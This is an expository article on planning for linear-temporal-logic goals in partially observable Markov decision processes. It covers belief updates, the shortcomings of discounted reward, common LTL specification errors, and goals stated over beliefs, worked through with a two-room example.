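# Temporal-Logic Goals for Agents with Partial Observation

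## An agent that must act on observations alone

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world whose true state it cannot see. The state changes partly by chance and partly in response to the agent's actions, and after each change the agent receives an observation that may leave several states possible. Åström (1965) studied such processes as a control problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought the model into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels sometimes overshoot and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner.

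Most work on POMDPs gives the agent a numerical reward. A goal can also describe an entire sequence of events, as in "keep visiting both A and B, and never enter D". Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite sequences, can express such goals exactly. These goals usually concern the states the world passes through, but the agent has only observations to act on, and this mismatch causes much of the subject's difficulty.

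### The model, and a world with two rooms

A POMDP has a finite set S of states with a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions and a finite set Z of observations. Its transition function T gives the probability T(s, u)(s′) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action u in state s. Its observation function obs assigns one observation to each state, so two states with the same observation look identical to the agent. Goals are written in terms of atomic propositions (basic true-or-false facts), and a labelling function labels each state with the set of propositions that hold in it. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, plan for LTL goals in such a labelled model, with noisy observations.

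In a small example, an agent starts in a hall H. From there the action "go" leads to room A or room B, with probability 1/2 each, and from either room "go" leads back to H. The two rooms look the same to the agent. The action "stop" leads from H, A or B to an end state E, which the agent recognises and cannot leave. The observations are therefore "hall", "room" and "end". Room A has the label a, room B has the label b, E has the label e, and the hall has an empty label.

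A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀ u₀ s₁ u₁ s₂ …, in which every step has positive probability. An agent that always chooses "go" might produce H, A, H, B, H, B and so on, with "go" between each state and the next. If it stops, the run continues forever in E. A temporal goal depends only on the sequence of labels along the run. The agent in the two-room world sees only "hall, room, hall, room", whichever rooms it enters.

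When every state has its own observation, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). At the opposite extreme, all states share a single observation and the agent is blind. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, point out that a blind POMDP is the same as a probabilistic automaton, an older model in computer science.

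### Policies and memory

A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on the history, meaning the actions and observations so far. It may choose at random, giving each action a probability. The problem is hard because a policy must treat two runs with the same history alike, even if their hidden states differ. For example, in the two-room world, no policy can stop in A and carry on in B.

Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a policy as a machine with a set of memory states, one of which is the initial state. One function chooses the next action (or a distribution over actions) from the current memory state, and another computes the next memory state from the current one, the action and the new observation. A policy is finite-memory if it needs only finitely many memory states. With a memoryless policy, which reacts only to the latest observation, the robot of Kaelbling and colleagues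 would do the same thing in every part of the building that looks the same. They add that randomness helps such a policy somewhat, since fixed reactions tend to trap the agent in loops.

If the goal is "enter A at least once, and then stop", the agent should visit many rooms before stopping, because it never learns which room it was in. The chance that A was among the first n rooms is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. A policy that stops after ten rooms succeeds with probability 1023/1024, but it needs memory to count them. Without memory or randomness, the best policy is to stop in the first room, which succeeds with probability 1/2. A memoryless policy that stops at random, with probability 0.01 in each room, succeeds with probability 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Randomness replaces memory here, but an agent that remembers its whole history can do just as well with a deterministic policy.

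### Belief and belief support

An agent that knows the model can work out how likely each hidden state is. Its belief b is a probability distribution over S given its history. Suppose that it takes action u and then observes z. For each state s′ with obs(s′) = z, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · T(s, u)(s′) / Pr(z | b, u),

and for every other state it is 0. The sum is the probability of arriving in s′, and the denominator, the total probability of observing z, makes the new values add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. In the two-room world the belief starts with all its weight on H. After "go" and the observation "room" it is 1/2 on A and 1/2 on B, and after another "go" it is back on H.

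The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. It has an update rule of its own, which needs no numbers. If K is the current support, then after action u and observation z the new support is

K′ = { s′ : obs(s′) = z, and T(s, u)(s′) > 0 for some s in K }.

The new support contains every state that the action could lead to from a state in K and that fits the observation. The supports in the example are {H}, {A, B} and {E}. A model with |S| states has at most 2^|S| − 1 supports, so algorithms can in principle search them all, whereas its possible beliefs form a continuum. Terminology varies, and Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) call the support the "belief".

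A belief can change a great deal while its support stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, the third of which is a recognisable goal. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the other three squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief in squares one, two and four becomes 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east without seeing the goal, it is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, but the support is still the same three squares.

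The belief contains everything the agent can learn from its history about the *current* state, so Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic. The agent needs nothing more when rewards depend only on the current state and action, but temporal goals also depend on the past. When the agent is in the hall, its belief gives H probability 1 whether it has visited no rooms or fifty, but the chance that it has already been in A is 0 after no visits and almost 1 after fifty. An agent with a temporal goal must therefore track its progress as well as its position, usually by making progress part of the state.

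### Noisy observations and other variants

Real sensors err, so one fixed observation per state looks like a strong assumption. Many definitions, including those of Kaelbling et al. and Zhou et al., instead let the new state and the action determine a probability O(s′, u)(z) for each observation. The belief update then multiplies the sum by this probability. Suppose the agent carries a thermometer that reads "warm" with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.2 in room B, and "cold" otherwise. After "go" and a reading of "warm", the belief in A is (0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.8. The support is still {A, B}, because a "warm" reading is possible in both rooms.

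Noise of this sort adds no new difficulty in principle. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) removes it by enlarging the state space. Each new state is a pair (s, z) of an old state and the observation it has just produced, and the probability of moving from (s, z) to (s′, z′) under action u is T(s, u)(s′) · O(s′, u)(z′). The observation of (s, z) is always z, so all the randomness is now in the transitions. In the example, room A splits into "A, warm" and "A, cold", which the agent enters from the hall with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and room B splits into "B, warm" and "B, cold", with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The new model can have up to |S| · |Z| states.

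Some authors attach observations to transitions instead of states. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) do this in *Revelations*, calling the observations signals, and note that the two forms are equivalent up to a modest increase in size. If the starting state is uncertain, one can add a new, recognisable first state that leads to the possible starting states with the right probabilities.

### What it means to succeed

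Once the policy is fixed, the probability of any finite beginning of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the model's probabilities for the moves. These probabilities determine the probability that an infinite run satisfies any given temporal goal.

A goal is achievable almost surely if some policy meets it with probability 1. It is achievable positively if some policy meets it with probability above 0. It is achievable limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, some policy meets it with probability at least 1 − ε. The quantitative problem is to compute or approximate the highest probability with which any policy can meet the goal (strictly the supremum, since there may be no best policy).

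The two-room world shows how these cases differ. An agent that always goes on visits A infinitely often with probability 1, because the chance of missing A for n rooms in a row shrinks to 0 as n grows. The goal "enter A at least once, and then stop" is achievable limit-surely but not almost surely. Any policy that stops does so after finitely many rooms, with some chance that all of them were B, and a policy that never stops fails. For the goal "stop directly from A", the best probability is 1/2, since the agent can stop only once and each room is as likely to be A as B. With the thermometer, it could wait for a warm reading and succeed with probability 0.8. An agent that could see which room it was in would achieve all three goals with probability 1.

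The distinction matters for computation, because [what an algorithm can decide](#) differs sharply between these kinds of success.

Chatterjee and colleagues stress in their robotics paper that success with probability 1 is robust to errors in the model's probabilities. Once a finite-memory policy is fixed, whether it succeeds with probability 1 depends only on which moves are possible. If "go" led to A with probability 1/100 instead of 1/2, an agent that always chose "go" would still visit A infinitely often with probability 1, but the best probability for "stop directly from A" would fall from 1/2 to 1/100.

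### Why a discounted reward is not enough

The standard objective for a POMDP is expected discounted reward. The agent receives a reward rₜ at each step t and maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that this equals the expected total reward without discounting if the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect plans for a run of about 100 steps.

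Order is the easier problem to fix. A reward that depends only on the present state and action is the same for entering B whether or not A came first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that there are tasks no such memoryless reward can express. The usual remedy is a reward machine, a finite automaton that follows the run and gives rewards based on its own internal state, so that it can reward entering B only after A.

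Even then, discounting itself can make the agent stop too soon. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent arrives in E after at least one visit to A. An agent that chooses to stop in its n-th room arrives in E on step 2n, so its expected discounted reward is γ²ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). For γ = 0.9 the best choice is n = 2, which meets the goal with probability only 3/4. For γ = 0.99 it is n = 5, with probability 31/32. Every discount factor below 1 makes the agent stop at some fixed point, although visiting more rooms would always raise its chance of success. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same preference for early success in general terms, and shows that it disappears when all episodes have the same length, because discounting then multiplies the reward for every success by the same factor.

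*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no choice of reward avoids the problem if the designer must fix the reward before knowing the transition probabilities. The proof compares a quick but risky route to a target with a slow but certain one. For example, the quick route might work at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise fail forever, while the slow route succeeds with probability 1/1000 at each step, and so eventually with probability 1. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 0.89 for the quick route and 0.09 for the slow one. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects the ranking, but a slow route with a one-in-a-million chance per step would reverse it again. The theorem holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, and for goals as simple as reaching a state or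 staying safe. The result is less damaging when the model is given in advance, because the designer can sometimes choose γ to suit the probabilities.

Discounted reward can also rank runs wrongly when the goal is to visit A infinitely often. With a reward of 1 per visit and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a run that visits A in each of the first ten steps and never again earns about 5.9. A run that visits A once every hundred steps forever earns less than 0.0001, although it is the only one of the two that meets the goal.

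Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward removes the bias towards early steps, but a memoryless reward still fails for some goals. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on an infinite average, so a car that makes the visit and a car that never leaves home receive the same average reward. The paper proves that average reward does work for every LTL goal if a reward machine supplies the rewards. That result is for fully observed models, and the reward machine has to follow an automaton built from the goal, so the designer must state the goal precisely before the reward can be defined. Partial observation makes the problem harder because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a reward that captured an LTL goal exactly would amount to computing the success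 probability itself, which no algorithm can do for all POMDPs.

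## Writing goals in linear temporal logic

Temporal logic began in philosophy in the early 1950s, when the logician Arthur Prior started adding operators for the past and future tenses to ordinary logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), one motive was the old problem of whether a statement about the future can already be true or false.

Pnueli (1977) applied temporal logic to computer programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Most earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that compute a result and halt. An operating system should never halt, so its correctness depends on what happens while it runs. For example, two processes must never use the same resource at once, and every request must eventually receive a response. A robot on permanent patrol has goals of the same kind.

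Pnueli used only two temporal operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always from now on", and pointed out that some useful requirements are more complicated. One is fairness between users, which requires that if user 1 asks for a resource before user 2 does, user 2 does not get it first. Modern LTL also has the operators X, for "next", and U, for "until". U can express the fairness requirement by stating that user 2 does not get the resource until user 1 has had it.

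### Syntax and semantics

An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of labels. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the standard grammar:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The grammar builds larger formulas from smaller ones, starting with "true" and the atomic propositions.

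Let σ₀ σ₁ σ₂ … be the labels along a run. Each formula is then true or false at each step:

- p is true at step i if p belongs to σᵢ.
- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both φ and ψ are.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The other operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, so it is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some later step. G φ stands for ¬F¬φ, so it is true at step i if φ is true at step i and every later step. φ ∨ ψ means "φ or ψ", and φ → ψ means "if φ then ψ", which is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. Prior's F referred strictly to later times, but Pnueli counted the present as part of the future, and LTL does the same. An agent already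 in room A therefore satisfies F a.

In the run H, A, H, B, H, B, … of the two-room world, the agent visits A once and then keeps returning to B forever. The run's labels are ∅, {a}, ∅, {b}, ∅, {b}, …. X a is true at step 0, because the agent is in A at step 1. F a is true at steps 0 and 1 and false from step 2 onwards. G F a is therefore false, since it requires F a to be true at every step. ¬b U a is true at step 0, because the agent reaches A before it enters B. The formula a is false, because without a temporal operator it concerns only step 0, when the agent is still in the hall.

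Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same label sequences satisfy both. Schön and colleagues use equivalence to decide whether a formula states the intended goal, because many formulas can correctly express the same goal.

A formula describes a single run. ¬G a means that a is false at some step of that run, not merely that it could become false. According to a note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, this confused many computer scientists, who took "the program doesn't always produce the right answer" to mean that it might produce a wrong one. In a POMDP, the probabilities of the runs describe what might happen, and the formula only classifies each run as a success or a failure.

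### A catalogue of goals

Most practical goals follow a few patterns. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues give a short list for mobile robots, and Chatterjee and colleagues use a similar one for POMDPs. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) compiled a larger catalogue of 22 patterns, starting from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature.

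The table applies eight patterns to the two-room world. The capital letters in the general formulas stand for conditions on the current state, such as "the agent is in a target state". The notation (H A)^ω means that H, A repeats forever, and E^ω means that the agent stays in the end state.

| Pattern | General formula | Example and plain reading | Satisfying run | Violating run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
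| Reachability | F T | F a: enter A at some point | H B H A E^ω | (H B)^ω |
| Safety | G L | G ¬e: never stop | (H A)^ω | H A E^ω |
| Reaching while avoiding | ¬O U T | ¬b U a: enter A, and do not enter B before that | H A (H B)^ω | H B (H A)^ω |
| Sequencing | F(S₁ ∧ F(S₂ ∧ F S₃)) | F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F e)): enter A, later B, and later stop | H A H B E^ω | H B H A E^ω |
| Coverage | F S₁ ∧ F S₂ ∧ F S₃ | F a ∧ F b ∧ F e: enter A, enter B and stop, in any order | H B H A E^ω | H A H A E^ω |
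| Recurrence | G F S | G F a: enter A infinitely often | (H B H A)^ω | H A (H B)^ω |
| Persistence | F G S | F G ¬b: from some point on, never enter B | H B H B (H A)^ω | (H A H B)^ω |
| Response | G(p → F q) | G(a → F b): after every visit to A, enter B at some point | (H A H B)^ω | H B H A E^ω |

A run that meets a reachability goal does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Similarly, a run that breaks a safety goal does so at a definite step. But no finite beginning of a run determines whether the whole run will meet a recurrence or persistence goal, so Zhou and colleagues insist on full LTL for these goals rather than the simpler version for finite runs.

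The names vary between authors. Chatterjee and colleagues call reachability "liveness", while Fainekos and colleagues use that word for recurrence.

In the reach-while-avoiding pattern, the agent must avoid obstacles only until it reaches the target. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) translates "avoid state A and reach state B" this way, as ¬A U B. The same phrase could also mean that the agent must never enter A, even after reaching B, which is written G ¬A ∧ F B. The choice affects what the agent should do. Suppose the agent in the two-room world has to reach A and avoid B instead. If it always goes on, it enters A before B with probability 1/2, but it is certain to enter B eventually. If it must never enter B, it should stop after the first room, which succeeds with probability 1/2.

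Recurrence and persistence differ only in the order of F and G. The run (H A)^ω satisfies G F a because the agent always visits A again. It does not satisfy F G a, which would require the agent to stay in A from some point on.

The patterns combine freely. "Keep visiting both A and B, and never enter D" becomes G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬d, where d is the label of D. Fainekos and colleagues work through a longer mission. A robot must visit region 2, then region 3, then region 4, and finally return to region 1 and stay there, avoiding regions 2 and 3 on the way back. If rᵢ means "the robot is in region i", the formula is

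F(r₂ ∧ F(r₃ ∧ F(r₄ ∧ ((¬r₂ ∧ ¬r₃) U G r₁)))).

It combines sequencing, avoidance and persistence. (Their logic is for continuous time and has no X, since a moment in continuous time has no next moment.)

### Mistakes in stating order and number

The sequencing formula is weaker than it looks. Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might well write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that visits the office, then the kitchen and then the office again satisfies this too. To rule out the early visit, they add the condition ¬office U kitchen. For three places the stricter formula is

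F(S₁ ∧ F(S₂ ∧ F S₃)) ∧ (¬S₂ U S₁) ∧ (¬S₃ U S₂).

It still lets the robot enter S₁ several times before S₂, and the catalogue has another pattern to prevent that.

The added condition can make a goal much harder. In the two-room world, an agent that always goes on satisfies F(a ∧ F b) with probability 1, since it will enter A at some point and B at some point after that. If it must also avoid entering B before A, its best probability is 1/2, because it fails if the first room is B.

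Order disappears altogether if one puts G in front of the sequencing formula. G F(a ∧ F b) looks like an instruction to visit A and then B, over and over. In fact it is equivalent to G F a ∧ G F b: if a run visits both rooms infinitely often, then after any step there is another visit to A, and after that another visit to B. The run (H A H A H B)^ω satisfies both formulas. Menghi and colleagues list the two versions as separate patterns, "sequenced patrolling" and "patrolling", but the formulas accept the same runs. Strict alternation needs extra conditions:

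(¬b U a) ∧ G(a → X(¬a U b)) ∧ G(b → X(¬b U a)).

After each visit to A, the agent may not be in A again until it has been in B, and vice versa. In the two-room world, the highest probability of achieving this goal is 0, because the rooms are random and will not alternate forever. The formula can also be too strict, because a robot that stays in a room for two steps violates it. Menghi and colleagues suggest a variation in which the restriction starts only when the robot leaves the room.

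Goals that count visits are also easy to get wrong. A single visit to A satisfies F(a ∧ F a), because the future includes the present. The formula that requires two visits is F(a ∧ X F a). The X operator also distinguishes two goals that sound alike. "Enter A at least once, and then stop" is F(a ∧ F e), while "stop directly from A" is F(a ∧ X e).

"Exactly once" is harder still to express. If a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, the correct formula is ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p), which rules out visits both before and after the one described. A common mistake is to write F(p ∧ X G ¬p), which rules out only later visits. Because F can pick out the last of many visits, a car that stops for petrol fifty times and then never again satisfies this formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the error among both students and researchers in formal methods,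 as well as in a published robotics paper. People who make it seem to assume that F refers to the first suitable moment. In the two-room world, an agent that visits many rooms and then stops is almost certain to satisfy the mistaken formula for "enter A exactly once". Its best probability of achieving the real goal is 1/2, by stopping after one room or two.

### Missing operators and empty promises

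Greenman and colleagues surveyed students and researchers over two years to find out how well people with some training understand LTL. Students got 47% of their answers wrong when translating short English sentences into formulas, and researchers got 28% wrong. Both groups did better when translating LTL into English, with error rates of about 23% for students and 15% for researchers.

The most common error in the formulas was a missing G. In every round of the survey, every question had at least one answer with this error. Without its G, the response goal G(a → F b) becomes a → F b, which requires b only if a is true at step 0. The agent in the two-room world starts in the hall, where a is false, so every run satisfies the shortened formula, whatever the agent does.

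People also misread U. φ U ψ requires ψ to happen, but many readers think φ can hold forever instead. Half of one group of students and nine of the eleven in another made this mistake. For example, an agent that immediately stops in the hall violates ¬b U a because it never enters A, even though it never enters B either. The weaker meaning has a separate operator, "weak until", written φ W ψ and defined as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Other readers assumed that φ must become false when ψ becomes true, but U places no condition on φ from that moment on.

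A correctly written response formula can still allow behavior the designer didn't intend. G(p → F q) is true of any run in which p never happens, so the agent in the two-room world can satisfy G(a → F b) by stopping in the hall. Similarly, a delivery robot can satisfy "whenever you pick up a parcel, deliver it eventually" by never picking one up. If the agent controls the trigger, the designer can add F p or G F p to require it. If the agent doesn't control the trigger, as with a fire alarm, adding either formula would make the agent fail whenever no alarm went off. One response can also satisfy the formula for many triggers. The run H A H A H A H B E^ω satisfies G(a → F b), although the agent enters A three times and B only once.

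Many errors come from ambiguity in the English requirement. For example, "Visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not imply an order. Two members of Menghi's team independently tried to express 436 requirements from robot development tools using the team's catalogue of patterns. At least one of them judged 102 of the requirements ambiguous. For another 156, neither saw any ambiguity, but they chose different patterns. They agreed on only 112, and the remaining 66 did not fit the catalogue as it then stood.

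Language models can now do much of the translation from English into formulas. Schön and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of English instructions, counting an answer as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference formula. The models scored 97% and 96% on commands for a mine rover, and 91% and 89% on instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects. Both scored about 74% on sentences with more deeply nested formulas. These models run in remote data centres, but the team's own translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, and it scored 95%, 80% and 66% on the same three sets. Its design guarantees that the formula is well-formed, but not that it is correct.

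A planner cannot detect that a well-formed formula expresses the wrong goal. The simplest check is to write one run that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it, then test both against the formula. Greenman and colleagues suggest that some of their participants would have avoided errors if the survey had required such a pair.

### What a formula leaves out

LTL describes the order of events but mostly ignores their timing. Pnueli noted that whether a system responds in ten milliseconds or ten seconds is a separate, quantitative question. "Infinitely often" also sets no deadline. An agent that visits A at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies G F a, although it soon spends almost all its time elsewhere.

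A designer can state a deadline in steps by using X repeatedly. For example, q ∨ X q ∨ X X q means that q happens within two steps. This makes formulas long, and it can turn an easy goal into an impossible one. In the two-room world, an agent can achieve G F a just by always going on. If it must instead be in A at least once in every 101 consecutive steps, the best probability is 0. Although the agent needs only two rooms on average to find A, whatever it does, it will eventually enter B 51 times in a row, which is enough to break the rule.

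A formula depends only on labels, so it also leaves out energy, distance and wear unless the designer adds propositions for them, such as "the battery is empty". If one policy reaches a target in two steps and another takes about a million, and both succeed with probability 1, F T ranks them equally. Discounted reward has the opposite fault of favouring speed over success. A designer who cares about both success and efficiency needs a second criterion, such as the lowest expected time or energy use among the policies most likely to succeed.

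LTL also cannot describe some patterns. For example, no LTL formula means exactly "p holds at every even step, and may or may not hold at the others". Such patterns are rare in practice, and people tend to think LTL cannot express things that it can. In the first round of the survey by Greenman and colleagues, students wrongly claimed four times that an English sentence had no LTL equivalent.

Finally, a run either satisfies a formula or violates it. An agent that visits A a million times and then stops violates G F a, as does one that never visits A. If a formula requires visiting three places, visiting two is no better than visiting none. Bouton and colleagues rank policies by the probability that a run satisfies the formula, which gives degrees of success to policies but not to runs. This ranking also doesn't settle how to choose between goals. A designer may have to decide whether a 99%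 chance of visiting two places is better than a 60% chance of visiting three, and LTL cannot express that preference.

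## Whether a goal concerns hidden states, observations or beliefs

The propositions a, b and e describe where the agent really is, but LTL also allows propositions about what the agent observes or believes. In the two-room world, "the agent is in room A" concerns the hidden state, "the agent sees a room" concerns the observation, and "the agent is more than 90% sure that it is in room A" concerns the belief. An agent that always goes on sees a room on its first step and enters A at some point with probability 1. But without a thermometer it will never be 90% sure that it is in A, because its belief in A never exceeds 1/2.

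### Visible objectives

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, call a goal, or objective, visible if any two runs with the same actions and observations either both meet it or both fail it. The goal F e is visible because the agent recognises the end state. F(a ∨ b) is also visible because a ∨ b is true exactly when the agent sees a room. F a is not visible because the runs (H A)^ω and (H B)^ω look the same to the agent, but only (H A)^ω satisfies it.

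The observations that show whether a goal is met may come late. Suppose a bell rings whenever the agent walks from A back into the hall. G F a then becomes visible, because infinitely many visits to A produce infinitely many rings. But the agent can't tell which room it is in until it leaves, so "stop directly from A" is still not visible.

Visible goals can still be hard to plan for. All the hardness results that Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove for POMDPs hold even for visible goals. The agent can judge its success from its observations, but the hidden state still affects what it will observe next.

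### Achieving a goal without knowing it

An agent that always chooses "go" visits both rooms with probability 1, and if it knows the model, it can work this out before it starts. But it can never be certain that it has already visited both. After ten room visits, the probability that it has is 511/512, and further visits only bring this closer to 1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same point more generally. A policy depends on observations while the goal concerns real states, so an agent can achieve its goal without knowing it.

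An agent needs to know that it has achieved its goal if it has to react to its success, for example by stopping or reporting back, but not on an endless patrol, where it should carry on anyway. *Planning for Contingencies* (1996) therefore treats gaining information as a planning task like any other, which may need a long and complicated series of actions. A planner that handles such tasks has to represent both the state of the world and its own knowledge of that state.

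Some planners require the agent to be certain that it is in a goal state. In *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023), a run ends only when the goal states have a total probability of 1 under the agent's belief, and the best policy is the one that reaches such a belief in the fewest steps on average. If room A were the only goal state, an agent in the two-room world would never finish, however often it had been in A.

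*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter objective called belief-reachability. For a set X of target states, it requires that bₜ(s) = 1 for some state s in X at some step t, meaning the agent must know exactly which target state it is in. If A and B were both targets, seeing a room would be enough for the planner in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, but not for belief-reachability.

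Belief-reachability is never easier than reachability, since an agent with a correct model can be certain of being in a target state only if it is there. The two are equivalent if every target state has its own observation, as E does. For room A, the highest probability of reaching it is 1 and the highest probability of reaching it knowingly is 0, which is the largest possible gap. Occasional information can close this gap. If each visit to A had a 1% chance of triggering an unmistakable signal, an agent that kept going would eventually receive one with probability 1. But if it could visit only one room, it would reach A with probability 1/2 and know it was there with probability 1/200.

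One can also turn ordinary reachability into belief-reachability. Asadi and colleagues change the model so that an agent that enters the target never leaves, and add an action that ends the run. This action leads from the target to a success state and from anywhere else to a failure state, and the agent recognises both. By waiting long enough before using it, the agent can reach the success state with a probability as close as desired to the best probability of reaching the original target. In the two-room world, this is like letting the agent ask an outside observer, only once, whether it has been in A yet.

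Certainty can be too strict a standard for safety. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger describe a process that moves from its start to one of two safe states, which look the same. One state is permanent, and the other eventually leads to an unsafe state. If each has probability 1/2, the process stays safe forever with probability 1/2. The longer it stays safe, the closer the probability assigned to the permanent state comes to 1, but the belief's support always contains both states. An algorithm that replaced the hidden states with supports and treated the result as an ordinary Markov process would wrongly conclude that the process always becomes unsafe.

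### Distribution temporal logic

A goal can require a degree of confidence instead of certainty. *Linear Inequality LTL (iLTL)* (Kwon and Agha, 2004) introduced a version of LTL whose atomic propositions are linear inequalities on a probability distribution, and applied it to Markov chains, which are random processes without actions. For example, a formula might require that a network protocol's expected energy use always stay below some limit.

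Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*, brought this idea to POMDPs. Their logic combines conditions on hidden states with conditions on beliefs:

φ ::= R | ¬R | f | ¬f | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | F φ

Here R is any set of states, and the formula R is true when the current state is in that set. Similarly, f is any function that maps a belief b to a number, and the formula f is true when f(b) < 0. The other symbols mean the same as in LTL. The grammar has no G and allows ¬ only in front of R or f, so every formula is co-safe, meaning that any run that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps.

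The function f can measure uncertainty, commonly as entropy, −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s), which is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when its belief is split evenly between two states. Jones and colleagues give the example of an agent that flips one of three coins, which land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The agent should name the most likely coin once the entropy is below 0.8 bits. If the first three flips are tails, the entropy is still 0.94 bits. A fourth tail lowers it to 0.72 bits and raises the belief in the coin that favours tails to 0.83, so the agent should name that coin. An LTL formula about which coin is in play cannot express this rule, because the coin stays the same throughout.

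When a formula also mentions hidden states, the agent's record of actions and observations gives only a probability that the formula holds. Jones and colleagues calculate this probability by listing every sequence of hidden states that fits the record and adding up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula. Their method evaluates a finished run but does not find a policy.

In one test, a simulated robot looked for survivors in two rooms and carried them out of danger. The formula required that the survivors be safe and that the robot's estimates for each room have low entropy. One strategy switched rooms at fixed intervals, and the other stayed in a room until the entropy of its estimates there was low enough. Over 250 trials, the average probability of satisfying the formula was 0.855 with the fixed intervals and 0.992 with the entropy rule. The proportion of trials in which all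 survivors were actually safe at the end rose less, from 0.86 to 0.916.

### Planning with linear inequalities over beliefs

Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, show how to plan for goals about beliefs. Their logic, sc-iLTL, is the co-safe part of iLTL. It has the usual operators X, U and F, and each atomic proposition has the form

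Σₛ p(s) · b(s) > c,

where the weights p(s) and the threshold c are fixed numbers. With weight 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, this gives propositions such as b(A) > 0.9. Entropy is not linear, but "some state has a belief above 0.9" is simply a series of such inequalities joined by "or". The agent calculates its belief from its actions and observations, so every sc-iLTL goal is visible. But because a belief covers only the current state, a goal such as being 99% sure of *having been* in A needs a record of past visits in the model's states.

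Ordinary LTL may be unable to express even a simple belief threshold. Suppose the agent with the thermometer can also choose "wait", which keeps it in the same room and gives it a fresh reading. Each warm reading multiplies the odds that the room is A by 4, and each cold reading divides them by 4. The belief in A first exceeds 0.9 when warm readings in that room outnumber cold ones by two (it is then 16/17, or about 0.94). Cold readings may first build up a lead of any size, so checking F(b(A) > 0.9) requires counting without limit. No finite automaton can do this, so no LTL formula over hidden states or observations expresses the goal.

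Xuan and Wang's own example is a drone that must locate a moving target on a 4 × 4 grid and then fly to a landing zone. Its sensor detects the target only in nearby squares and reports only a rough direction. If the target is directly below, the sensor reports north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west with equal probability. Let m mean that some hidden state has a belief above 0.9, and let g mean that the drone is certain to be at the landing zone. The goal is

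F m ∧ F g ∧ (¬g U m).

A formula about the drone's real position cannot replace m, because the drone may hover directly above the target and still be less than 90% sure where it is.

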